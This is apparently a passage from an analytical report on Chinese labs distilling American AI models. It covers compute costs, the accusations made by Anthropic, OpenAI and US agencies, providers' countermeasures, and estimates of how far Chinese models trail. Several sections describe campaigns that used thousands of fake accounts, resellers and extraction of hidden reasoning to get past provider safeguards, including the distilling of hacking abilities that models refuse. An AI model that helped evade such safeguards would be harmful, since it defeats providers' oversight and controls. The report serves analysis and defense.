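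The compute cost, in a simplified version of their formula, is

C = 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

The first term is the compute for training the student, the second is for running the teacher on the student's training text, and the third is for training the teacher. Whether distillation is worthwhile depends on which of these a lab has to spend its own compute on.

If the compute used to train and run the teacher isn't counted, distillation beats ordinary pretraining up to a certain amount of student compute, which is higher for larger students. Beyond that amount, ordinary pretraining matches distillation and can surpass it. With enough real text, an ordinarily pretrained model can reach the lowest loss its size allows, while a distilled student is also limited by its teacher's errors unless the teacher is ideally matched to it.

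If the lab has to run an existing teacher, the second term can be large. For a student like LongCat-2.0, with 48 billion active parameters and 35 trillion tokens, a teacher with 100 billion active parameters would add 7 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 70 percent of the student's own training compute. A smaller teacher takes less compute but provides a weaker target.

If the lab also has to train the teacher and wants only one student, ordinary pretraining always gives a lower loss for the same total compute. Training a teacher makes sense only if it will have several students or is itself useful as a product.

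The experiments measured loss on ordinary web text and used the teacher model's full probabilities, so they don't directly predict how well fine-tuning on an API's answers improves reasoning. The results apply best to a Chinese lab distilling its own large model or a model whose parameters it can download.

### What 100 billion teacher tokens cost

A lab that fine-tunes on an American model's answers avoids the cost of training a teacher, but it has to buy the text. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude, so that is a reasonable size for a large effort. Training a student with 48 billion active parameters on this text once would take

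C = 6 × (4.8 × 10^10) × (10^11) = 2.9 × 10^22 FLOP

which is about 0.3 percent of a 10^25 FLOP pretraining run. Going through the data two or three times, as DeepSeek did, would raise this to between 0.6 and 0.9 percent. A cluster of 2,000 H100s could make one pass in about 11 hours, at the 40 percent utilization and 90 percent running time assumed earlier. At $2.25 per chip-hour, the useful chip time would cost around $45,000.

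The API bill is much larger. Each dollar the provider charges per million tokens adds $100,000, so the text would cost $1 million at an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens and $5 million at $50. Even $1 million is more than 20 times the training cost, though it is under 1 percent of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on R&D compute in a year.

The actual cost could be higher or lower. Prompts usually cost less per token than answers, but a lab also pays for answers it later discards. If half the answers are wrong, each usable token costs twice as much. Using the teacher as a grader shifts the cost toward input tokens. Grading 5.1 million attempts of 8,000 tokens each would mean sending the teacher 41 billion tokens, although its replies could be short.

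A lab that can run the teacher itself pays less. DeepSeek spent about 5,000 chip-hours, or $10,000, generating the 4.3 billion tokens for its students. At the same rate, 100 billion tokens would cost about $230,000.

At API prices, however, a lab could not afford to pretrain a model entirely on text from a teacher model. Buying 35 trillion tokens at $10 per million would cost $350 million, while the chip time for a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $16 million at the rental price used above. Pretraining on web pages, books and code is far cheaper, though the text is worse.

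The student therefore needs to start from a base model that already has most of the knowledge the student will use, and a weak base limits what post-training can add. When DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on its own smaller base models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, the models made no meaningful progress on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. A lab can avoid paying for pretraining only by starting from a base that someone else has released, as DeepSeek did when it distilled R1 into Qwen and Llama models.

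## What is known about Chinese labs' use of American models

Anthropic has attributed more than 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to Chinese labs that it accuses of collecting training data. There is strong evidence that Chinese labs queried American models on a large scale, but weaker evidence of what they did with the answers. Nobody outside the labs has measured how much their models improved as a result.

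Distillation is legal and common. Google makes its small Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, as Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a Georgetown University research center, explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). OpenAI offers its business customers distillation tools, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). The dispute is about permission, and Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, distinguishes authorized from adversarial distillation. American labs forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, and Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Toner describes violating such restrictions as a breach of contract.

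### The disclosures of February 2026

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Lab | Exchanges | Abilities sought | Basis for naming the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
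| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | Metadata, infrastructure and the timing of product launches |

MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the total. DeepSeek, the lab that Americans most often associate with distillation, accounts for less than 1 percent.

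The labs reached Claude through resellers running large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers, so Anthropic couldn't attribute all of its traffic to the labs. Anthropic looked for thousands of near-identical prompts aimed at one narrow skill, and compared internet addresses and other technical traces. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in all three attributions, but it published no logs, so outsiders can't check them.

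The MiniMax case is the most convincing because Anthropic found the traffic before MiniMax had released the model it was training. MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's launch. This is weak evidence on its own, since many paying customers also switch quickly, but the traffic also fit MiniMax's public product plans.

Ordinary testing could produce as many exchanges as DeepSeek's 150,000. SWE-bench Verified, a common coding test, has 500 tasks. If a model takes 50 steps per task and each step counts as an exchange, six runs would be enough. But DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which points to training, since a lab that only wanted to compare models would have no reason to ask for that.

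OpenAI had made a similar accusation eleven days earlier, telling the House Select Committee on China in a memo that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). According to the memo, as quoted in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs automatically and hid their traffic behind third-party services. Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people with suspected links to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini but named no company.

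### Later accusations

On April 23, 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems." The office said it planned to help American companies and take steps to hold the foreign entities accountable. A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously passed a bill directing the government to identify and punish such campaigns, CNAS reports.

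In June, Anthropic told two senators that operators linked to Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges since April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on September 10, accused seven Chinese labs. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba from May through July, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The June count didn't include at least 122 million of those, so either Alibaba's traffic rose sharply in the summer or Anthropic had overlooked most of it.

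DeepSeek's total also rose, to more than 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July. At that rate, DeepSeek would have matched its February total in a little over four hours.

Two days before Anthropic's report, the NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusation so far. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun, another Chinese startup. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and say the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

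OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot at the end of the month, alleging wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, first seen in early July, to extract the models' reasoning that OpenAI hides from users. The operators got the models to reproduce this reasoning without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering its databases. But OpenAI offered no hard evidence linking the operation to Moonshot, as Johnson points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026).

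### Replies from China

China's Ministry of Commerce called the agencies' accusations groundless on September 9 and threatened countermeasures if the US used the accusations to suppress Chinese companies. A spokesperson said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation to let models learn from one another (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Global Times). This reply denies the accusations but also defends the practice. If distilling a rival's model is normal, Chinese companies would have little reason to avoid it.

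The accused companies have said less. Alibaba didn't respond when the Global Times asked about the June letter (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026). Chen and Zhang instead quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder" behind it.

Before the 2026 disclosures, DeepSeek said in its R1 paper that it had not deliberately included OpenAI-generated text in the pretraining data for R1's base model, but that some of the web pages it had collected contained many answers from OpenAI's models. That statement doesn't cover Claude or the later campaigns.

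The ministry's charge of a double standard has some merit. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries, according to Fortune (2026). But the settlement does not affect whether Chinese labs broke Anthropic's terms.

American law offers no simple remedy. Export controls don't cover distillation, as Osmonbekov reports in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (2026). Just Security notes that nobody has settled whether a model's outputs can be trade secrets, and it considers the use of false credentials a more direct basis for prosecution. It recommends starting with the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named companies. Z.ai has been on that list since January 2025 for aiding China's military, yet Anthropic attributes to it 3.4 million exchanges over 17 days in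 June and July 2026.

### From exchanges to tokens

Anthropic reports the number of exchanges, but the value of a training set depends on how much useful text it contains. If each exchange has 10,000 tokens, 10 million exchanges yield 100 billion tokens. That is more than 20 times as much text as DeepSeek used to fine-tune the smaller models it distilled from R1, but 0.3 percent of a 35-trillion-token pretraining corpus.

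Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges disclosed in February contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,000 to 25,000 per exchange. The security agencies wrote of "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges," which literally would mean about 1,000 per exchange, though they probably didn't mean it as a measurement.

Both figures could be right, because agents resend the same text many times. Suppose a coding task takes 50 exchanges, and each one adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation. If the agent sends the whole conversation every time, the average exchange contains 25,500 tokens. But the finished conversation contains only 50,000 tokens of distinct text, or 1,000 per exchange.

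A lab also has to discard wrong, repetitive or unhelpful answers. The table shows the result if exchanges are a tenth as long as assumed, and then if only a tenth of that text is usable.

| Lab and period | Exchanges (million) | 10,000 tokens each (billion) | 1,000 tokens each (billion) | 1,000 each, a tenth usable (billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, disclosed in February | 0.15 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
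| Moonshot, disclosed in February | 3.4 | 34 | 3.4 | 0.34 |
| MiniMax, disclosed in February | 13 | 130 | 13 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July | 12.1 | 121 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Moonshot, May to July | 23 | 230 | 23 | 2.3 |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 | 1,510 | 151 | 15 |

MiniMax's data would be a very large post-training set under the first assumption and a modest one under the last, less than a third the size of the R1 students' 4.3-billion-token set. It would not come close to replacing a pretraining corpus under any of the assumptions.

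Even the lowest figure for Alibaba's traffic is more than three times the size of the R1 students' training set. The highest is 4 percent of a 35-trillion-token corpus, which is far too little to pretrain a model from scratch but would be enough to form a noticeable part of the pretraining data.

CNAS argues that the February exchanges, even divided among the three labs, exceed R1's fine-tuning set by "orders of magnitude." An equal split of Lambert's estimate would give each lab 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens CNAS uses for R1, so the gap is closer to one order of magnitude. The split was also far from equal, and DeepSeek's share would be at most 4 billion tokens, less than R1's set.

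### Did the exchanges become training data?

The companies making the accusations have a commercial interest in them. Anthropic competes with the labs it named, and Osmonbekov connects the Alibaba dispute to how investors would value Anthropic when it goes public. Anthropic also supports chip export controls and, in its February post, cited distillation as a reason to keep them. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) also discusses this point.

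Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements, company disclosures and government documents. It found Chinese organizations using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways to train domestic rivals. These documents are better evidence of training use than a count of exchanges, because they weren't written to persuade Washington. But they don't show that output from every campaign Anthropic described was used to train a particular model.

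The security agencies' advisory contains mistakes that weaken it as corroboration. It lists models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes Claude 3.7, which came out after R1's release in January 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after mid-2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would still be too recent for the stated period. The sources listed for Moonshot include gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download. The agencies don't say how much of their information came from the American labs, so the advisory may not be independent of those labs.

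Some of the traffic was probably unrelated to distillation. According to the same advisory, MiniMax's engineers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for their everyday software work. That can speed up a lab's research without training a model on Claude's output. Anthropic tried to separate the two kinds of use by looking for repetitive prompts, but hasn't published an error rate.

A Chinese model that sounds like Claude or ChatGPT is weak evidence too. A model can pick up ChatGPT's phrasing from public web pages, as DeepSeek's statement about its web data suggests. It can also pick up the phrasing from another Chinese model. Most leading Chinese labs release their models for download, and CNAS notes that a lab can freely distill from a competitor that has already distilled an American model. A lab's own exchanges with Claude may therefore understate how much it has gained from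 Claude.

CNAS also cites the labs' behavior as evidence that distillation benefits them, since putting so much effort into it would otherwise be "a remarkable strategic error." That is probably true, but even a small benefit might justify the cost. At an illustrative $10 per million tokens, even 1.5 trillion tokens would cost Alibaba $15 million, less than a thousandth of its planned annual investment in AI.

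ByteDance's reported choice is more informative. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, barred researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result, according to *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026). Accepting slower progress suggests that Zhang expected distillation to help. ByteDance also has far more compute than the startups, so it could more easily do without distillation.

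The agencies infer from the size and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central to Chinese AI. Toner told the Senate in April that distillation clearly helps Chinese labs but is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they are so close behind American ones. Toner's view fits the public evidence better, though it predates Alibaba's 151 million exchanges. A direct test would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, which only the labs have the means to do.

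### Countermeasures

American labs have responded mostly with technical defenses. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now share information about distillation attempts. Trump administration officials have threatened sanctions, but OpenAI president Greg Brockman said in July that technology could also solve the problem, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026).

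Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detailed results, reporting that new measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. Anthropic limits access to Claude's reasoning, uses automatic classifiers to block attempts to extract it, and has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt. According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026), Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

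Anthropic also tested how much the hidden reasoning matters. A student model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8 percent. Training on summaries is therefore less effective, but it still produces a model that is capable at programming. We can't tell how much of the improvement the summaries preserved without the student's score before training.

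According to EconoTimes, the 90 to 99 percent reduction applies to reasoning tokens, not to final answers or grading. The figure also excludes any extraction that Anthropic didn't detect.

Stricter defenses can inconvenience honest customers. Anthropic's classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1 percent of harmless requests, but that could still be nearly 1,000 in every million. The security agencies suggest subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers. For a customer wrongly suspected, this would be worse than being blocked, because they might never find out.

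OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, describes a similar mix of model training, checks on individual requests and investigations of coordinated campaigns. Anthropic warns that distillers will otherwise move to whichever model has the weakest protection. The delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 may be an early sign that access has become harder, though a shortage of chips could also explain it.

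## How far Chinese models trail, and what compute alone would predict

The best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with a range of four to 14 months. If only compute mattered, a lab with a tenth of the leader's training compute would be ten to 17 months behind. Either Chinese labs get more from their compute than this simple calculation assumes, or one of its inputs is wrong.

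### Measured lags

Epoch AI's figure comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. The blogger scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the method estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The method then gives each model the score that best predicts all of its results.

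In December 2025, the latest month in the comparison by country, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with 154 points, while the best models from Alibaba and Moonshot had about 145. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, so a nine-point gap equals almost eight months of progress.

In a newer comparison, from May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models (those anyone can download) had trailed closed ones by four months on average since January. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so China's lag behind the US has probably shortened too. But the average gap in scores was still eight points, which would take almost seven months to close at 14 points a year. American models probably improved faster than usual in early 2026, in which case the shorter lag doesn't mean that Chinese models came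 much closer in ability.

The US government's AI evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a longer lag. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the larger V4 model, on nine benchmarks in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. V4 Pro was the best Chinese model CAISI had tested, as Kimi K2 Thinking had been when CAISI evaluated it in November 2025. On CAISI's scale, which works like chess ratings, V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5 has more than 12 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

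Chinese models have been catching up in hacking, at least until recently. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, finds that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 were six to ten months behind.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is the best evidence that China nearly caught up. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. K3 also beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests by the outside evaluator Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional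 view that Chinese models lag by six to eight months, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

Moonshot's choice of benchmarks accounts for part of that result. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 test vision or agentic skills, and none test hacking, long texts or advanced mathematics. On an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, K3 scored between Opus 4.8, released 49 days earlier, and Fable 5, released 37 days earlier, so the lag was 1.2 to 1.6 months. But scaling01 used early results from Epoch AI and Moonshot to estimate K3's ECI at 155.5, between the scores of two OpenAI models that were 4.4 and 5.3 months old. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

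The difference was much larger in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. UK AISI and CAISI had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the public versions would have done worse.

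Newer American models have since moved further ahead. In Artificial Analysis' September comparison, *GPT-6 Astra vs. Kimi K3*, the OpenAI model scored 53 and K3 scored 44. By December 8, the best Chinese model was MiniMax's M4 with 47 points, 18 behind Claude Fable 5.2, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). In January, the best American and Chinese models had been four points apart.

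The index changed during the year, so the January and December figures aren't directly comparable. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to private test sets in September to prevent gaming, and Huxiu reports that private questions now make up 60 percent of the total. New releases also affected the gap, which grew from 12 points to 18 in a little over a month as the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one.

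| Measure | Models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese models | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| ECI, early 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 |
| CAISI's nine benchmarks, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| AISI's hacking tests, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Artificial Analysis, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Unofficial ECI, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |

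### Why the estimates disagree

Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident, more easily than for one they have never seen. According to DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about as capable as models released two months earlier. CAISI, which chose its tests before seeing any results, found V4 Pro level with GPT-5, released eight months earlier. The table shows CAISI's scores in percent.

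| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three mathematics competitions (average) | 98 | 94 | 96 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| PortBench (software, held out) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, held out) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71 | 46 | 32 |

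The two software tests make the cleanest comparison. V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by seven points on the public test and by 34 on PortBench, which CAISI built and has kept private. GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.6, another American model, also grows, from two points to 18, so PortBench separates all strong models more sharply. Some of V4 Pro's apparent parity on public tests therefore comes from those tests having become too easy. Its wider gap on PortBench could also mean that DeepSeek trained for the public test.

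The size of the gap also depends on the breadth of the test. K3 led the world at building web pages but scored zero on Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of professional tax work, where the best American model passed 10.8 percent of attempts. An attempt has to meet 95 percent of the grading criteria to pass, so a zero doesn't mean K3's work was worthless. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks and almost seven months behind on long simulated attacks, although AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

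Gaps stated as percentages are the hardest to interpret. Stanford University put the gap at 2.7 percent in March 2026. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June, which was a "record-low" 6 percent, so Bloomberg must have been measuring something different from Stanford. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3 percent in October, also as a record low. None of these figures converts directly into months. For example, V4 Pro was within two points of GPT-5.5 in the mathematics competitions, even though CAISI considers it eight months behind overall.

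The length of a lag also depends on the date it is measured from. Anthropic's employees had access to its Mythos Preview model from February 24, 2026. Anthropic announced the model on April 7 as part of a restricted program, then released Fable 5, which has a similar ECI, to the public in June. Extending the trend of Chinese scores, scaling01 expects a Chinese model to reach Mythos Preview's level around March 2027. The lag would then be nine months from Fable 5's release, 11 from the April announcement and 12 from the first known internal use. All three are much longer than K3's lag of four or five months, because K3's lag is measured from when American models passed an earlier level, before Mythos Preview.

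Chinese labs also use their models before releasing them, so dating models from first internal use would move the Chinese dates earlier too, which would shorten the lag. Release dates are the right measure for comparing what the public can use. They probably understate China's lag in how fast labs can do research with their own models, since scaling01 believes American labs have been holding back their strongest ones.

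### What a compute gap is worth in months

To convert a compute gap into time, we can ask how long ago the leading lab trained its models with as much compute as the follower uses now. If the compute in frontier training runs grows g-fold a year, a gap of G corresponds to

lag in months = 12 × log G / log g

With fivefold growth, a tenfold gap is worth 17 months. This assumes that the follower's methods are as old as the model it matches. In practice it can also use newer designs and data. If shared improvements make compute *a* times as effective each year, a smaller run today can match a larger one from the past, and the lag falls to

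lag in months = 12 × log G / (log g + log a)

The table compares a case with no shared progress to one with a threefold shared gain each year. The last two columns show how much more the follower would have to get from each operation to trail by only seven months.

| Compute gap | Lag, no shared progress | Lag, threefold shared progress | Advantage needed, no shared progress | Advantage needed, threefold shared progress |
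|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 17 months | 10 months | 3.9-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 20-fold | 22 months | 13 months | 7.8-fold | 4.1-fold |

At this rate, frontier compute grows 2.6-fold in seven months, so a lab seven months behind performs as if it had 1/2.6 of the leader's compute. If it has only a tenth, it is getting 3.9 times as much from each operation.

These figures are illustrative and rest on assumed growth rates. With Epoch AI's range of four- to sixfold annual compute growth, the 17 months would be between 15 and 20. The threefold rate for shared progress is less certain. In Patel and Han's small-scale experiments, better data and designs together almost doubled efficiency each year. If shared progress were exactly twofold a year, a tenfold compute gap would equal a 12-month lag, and the advantage needed would be 2.6-fold.

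Shared progress could also have been faster than threefold a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two before. The speedup began roughly when labs adopted reasoning models and more reinforcement learning, and Chinese labs adopted the same methods within months. If shared methods improved ninefold a year in that period, a tenfold compute gap would put Chinese models only seven months behind, which would account for their entire lag.

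The formula also treats ability as a smooth function of compute, which individual models don't follow closely. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates.

| Model | Release | Training FLOP | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (American) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 138.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (American) | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 141.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated (Chinese) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 141.8 |
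| Grok 4 (American) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (Chinese) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b (American) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 139.6 |
| GPT-5 (American) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |

The updated R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier, with an eighth of the compute. Grok 4 used about 100 times as much compute as Alibaba's Qwen3 and scored only two points higher, while GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with about an eighth of its compute. Much of this variation has nothing to do with nationality. Comparing Qwen3 with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, is more informative because they are close in compute and release date. Qwen3 scored almost six points higher. Alibaba may have been more efficient at that scale or trained more for the benchmarks. OpenAI also had little reason to put its best methods into a model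 it gave away.

### What could explain the shorter lag

The first possibility is that Chinese labs have more compute than the calculation assumes. They would need no special efficiency to trail by seven months if the compute gap were 2.6-fold, or 4.9-fold if shared progress is threefold a year. Parrack's estimate that a leading American lab has 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart falls between the two. Estimates for a particular model could be missing smuggled chips, rented chips, and compute spent on reinforcement learning or synthetic data. Even K3's pretraining compute is uncertain by a factor of 2.5, depending on whether it was trained on 20 trillion or 50 trillion tokens, and that uncertainty is as large as some of the advantages the calculation is meant to detect. Disclosed token counts and chip-hours would help resolve this more than another benchmark would.

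Tuning to benchmarks would make the lag look shorter than it is. With K3's lag of about 1.5 months on the Artificial Analysis index, a tenfold compute gap would leave a seven- or eightfold advantage to explain. With CAISI's estimate of eight months for V4 Pro, the same gap would leave a 3.4-fold advantage, or 1.6-fold with threefold shared progress. If Chinese models consistently fall further behind on new private tests than on public tests of the same skill and difficulty, tuning explains much of the advantage. CAISI's PortBench result suggests this, but the tests differ in difficulty, so it isn't conclusive.

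Chinese and American labs also copy each other's methods. Epoch AI points out that a gain narrows the gap only if it gives more help to the lab with less compute. The calculation with threefold shared progress already includes copying, so adding it as a separate advantage would count it twice. If copying is important, Chinese progress should slow when American labs keep a new method secret and recover once the method becomes known.

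Chinese labs' original efficiency work is easy to document, but it is harder to show that it helped close the gap. Moonshot's claimed 2.5-fold gain from K2 to K3 took about a year, which is slightly slower than the threefold gain a year that the calculation assumes for all labs. Sparse attention, which skips most of the earlier text when processing each token, mainly saves compute on long texts, so it helps more with reinforcement learning and serving users than with ordinary pretraining. Outsiders can test published Chinese designs by training small models on identical data, but they can't compare them with unpublished American designs to see which are better.

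Distillation could supply an advantage of the right size. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that it reduces the compute needed several-fold, but not tenfold. Distillation should also affect what models are good at. Public American models have safeguards against hacking requests, so a model distilled from them would learn less about hacking than about web design. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* treats K3's weak hacking results as support for the distillation allegations, but Moonshot may just have done little training on hacking. GLM-5.2 also fits this argument poorly, because it was only four to seven months behind in hacking even though Anthropic accuses its developer, Z.ai, of distillation too.

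Labs that lose access to the American models they distill from provide a better test. The Business Times reports that Z.ai delayed GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November 2026, and that a person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to American safeguards against distillation. The restrictions on rented chips took effect only on November 19, so they can hardly explain why training was already late. They will make later delays harder to interpret, because Z.ai now faces both obstacles. The most useful comparison would be between labs that lost only their access to American models and labs that lost only chips.

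If the compute gap keeps doubling about every 16 months, each doubling adds five months to the calculated lag, or three months with threefold shared progress. But up to K3's release the measured lag had, if anything, shortened, so something was offsetting the growing shortage of compute. The gap on the Artificial Analysis index has widened since then, as compute alone would predict, but stronger defenses against distillation would also widen it, and a few months of releases are too little to establish a trend.

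Pretraining loss could help separate the explanations, because it measures the base model before most distillation. Outsiders can calculate it for any Chinese base model with public weights, using text written after the model was trained. If the base model were 12 months behind and the finished model only five, post-training would have to account for the difference. If both were five months behind, better pretraining methods or uncounted compute would be more likely explanations. OpenAI's published losses can't be used for this yet, because they were measured on its private code, and a fair comparison requires testing both countries' models on the same text.

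## Whether distillation can replace frontier pretraining

Distillation probably lets a lab follow the frontier with several times less compute, but the Chinese labs closest to the frontier all still pretrain large models of their own. For distillation to replace that step, four things would have to be true:

1. The teacher's answers show every ability the student needs.
2. The student can absorb those abilities without much large-scale training of its own.
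3. The compute saved is as large as the compute gap.
4. The best models stay available as teachers.

None of these holds completely, and the last has become much less true since the summer of 2026.

### What a teacher's answers show

A teacher model's answers reveal its reasoning better than its knowledge. In OpenAI's tests on coding and defensive security, student models trained on a teacher's exact reasoning did better than those trained only on summaries of it, according to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. Anthropic's similar test on programming tasks had the same result. Chinese labs also seem to want reasoning most. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, a review of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026, describes frontier reasoning as the main target because it is the most expensive ability to build.

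Distillation can sometimes copy abilities that providers try to withhold. Publicly available American models refuse many hacking requests, yet Anthropic says that Z.ai distilled the hacking abilities of leading American models.

Knowledge is harder to collect because a teacher model outputs a fact only when a prompt calls for it. Even the largest known collections of teacher answers are much smaller than a pretraining corpus, so a lab has to choose which subjects to cover.

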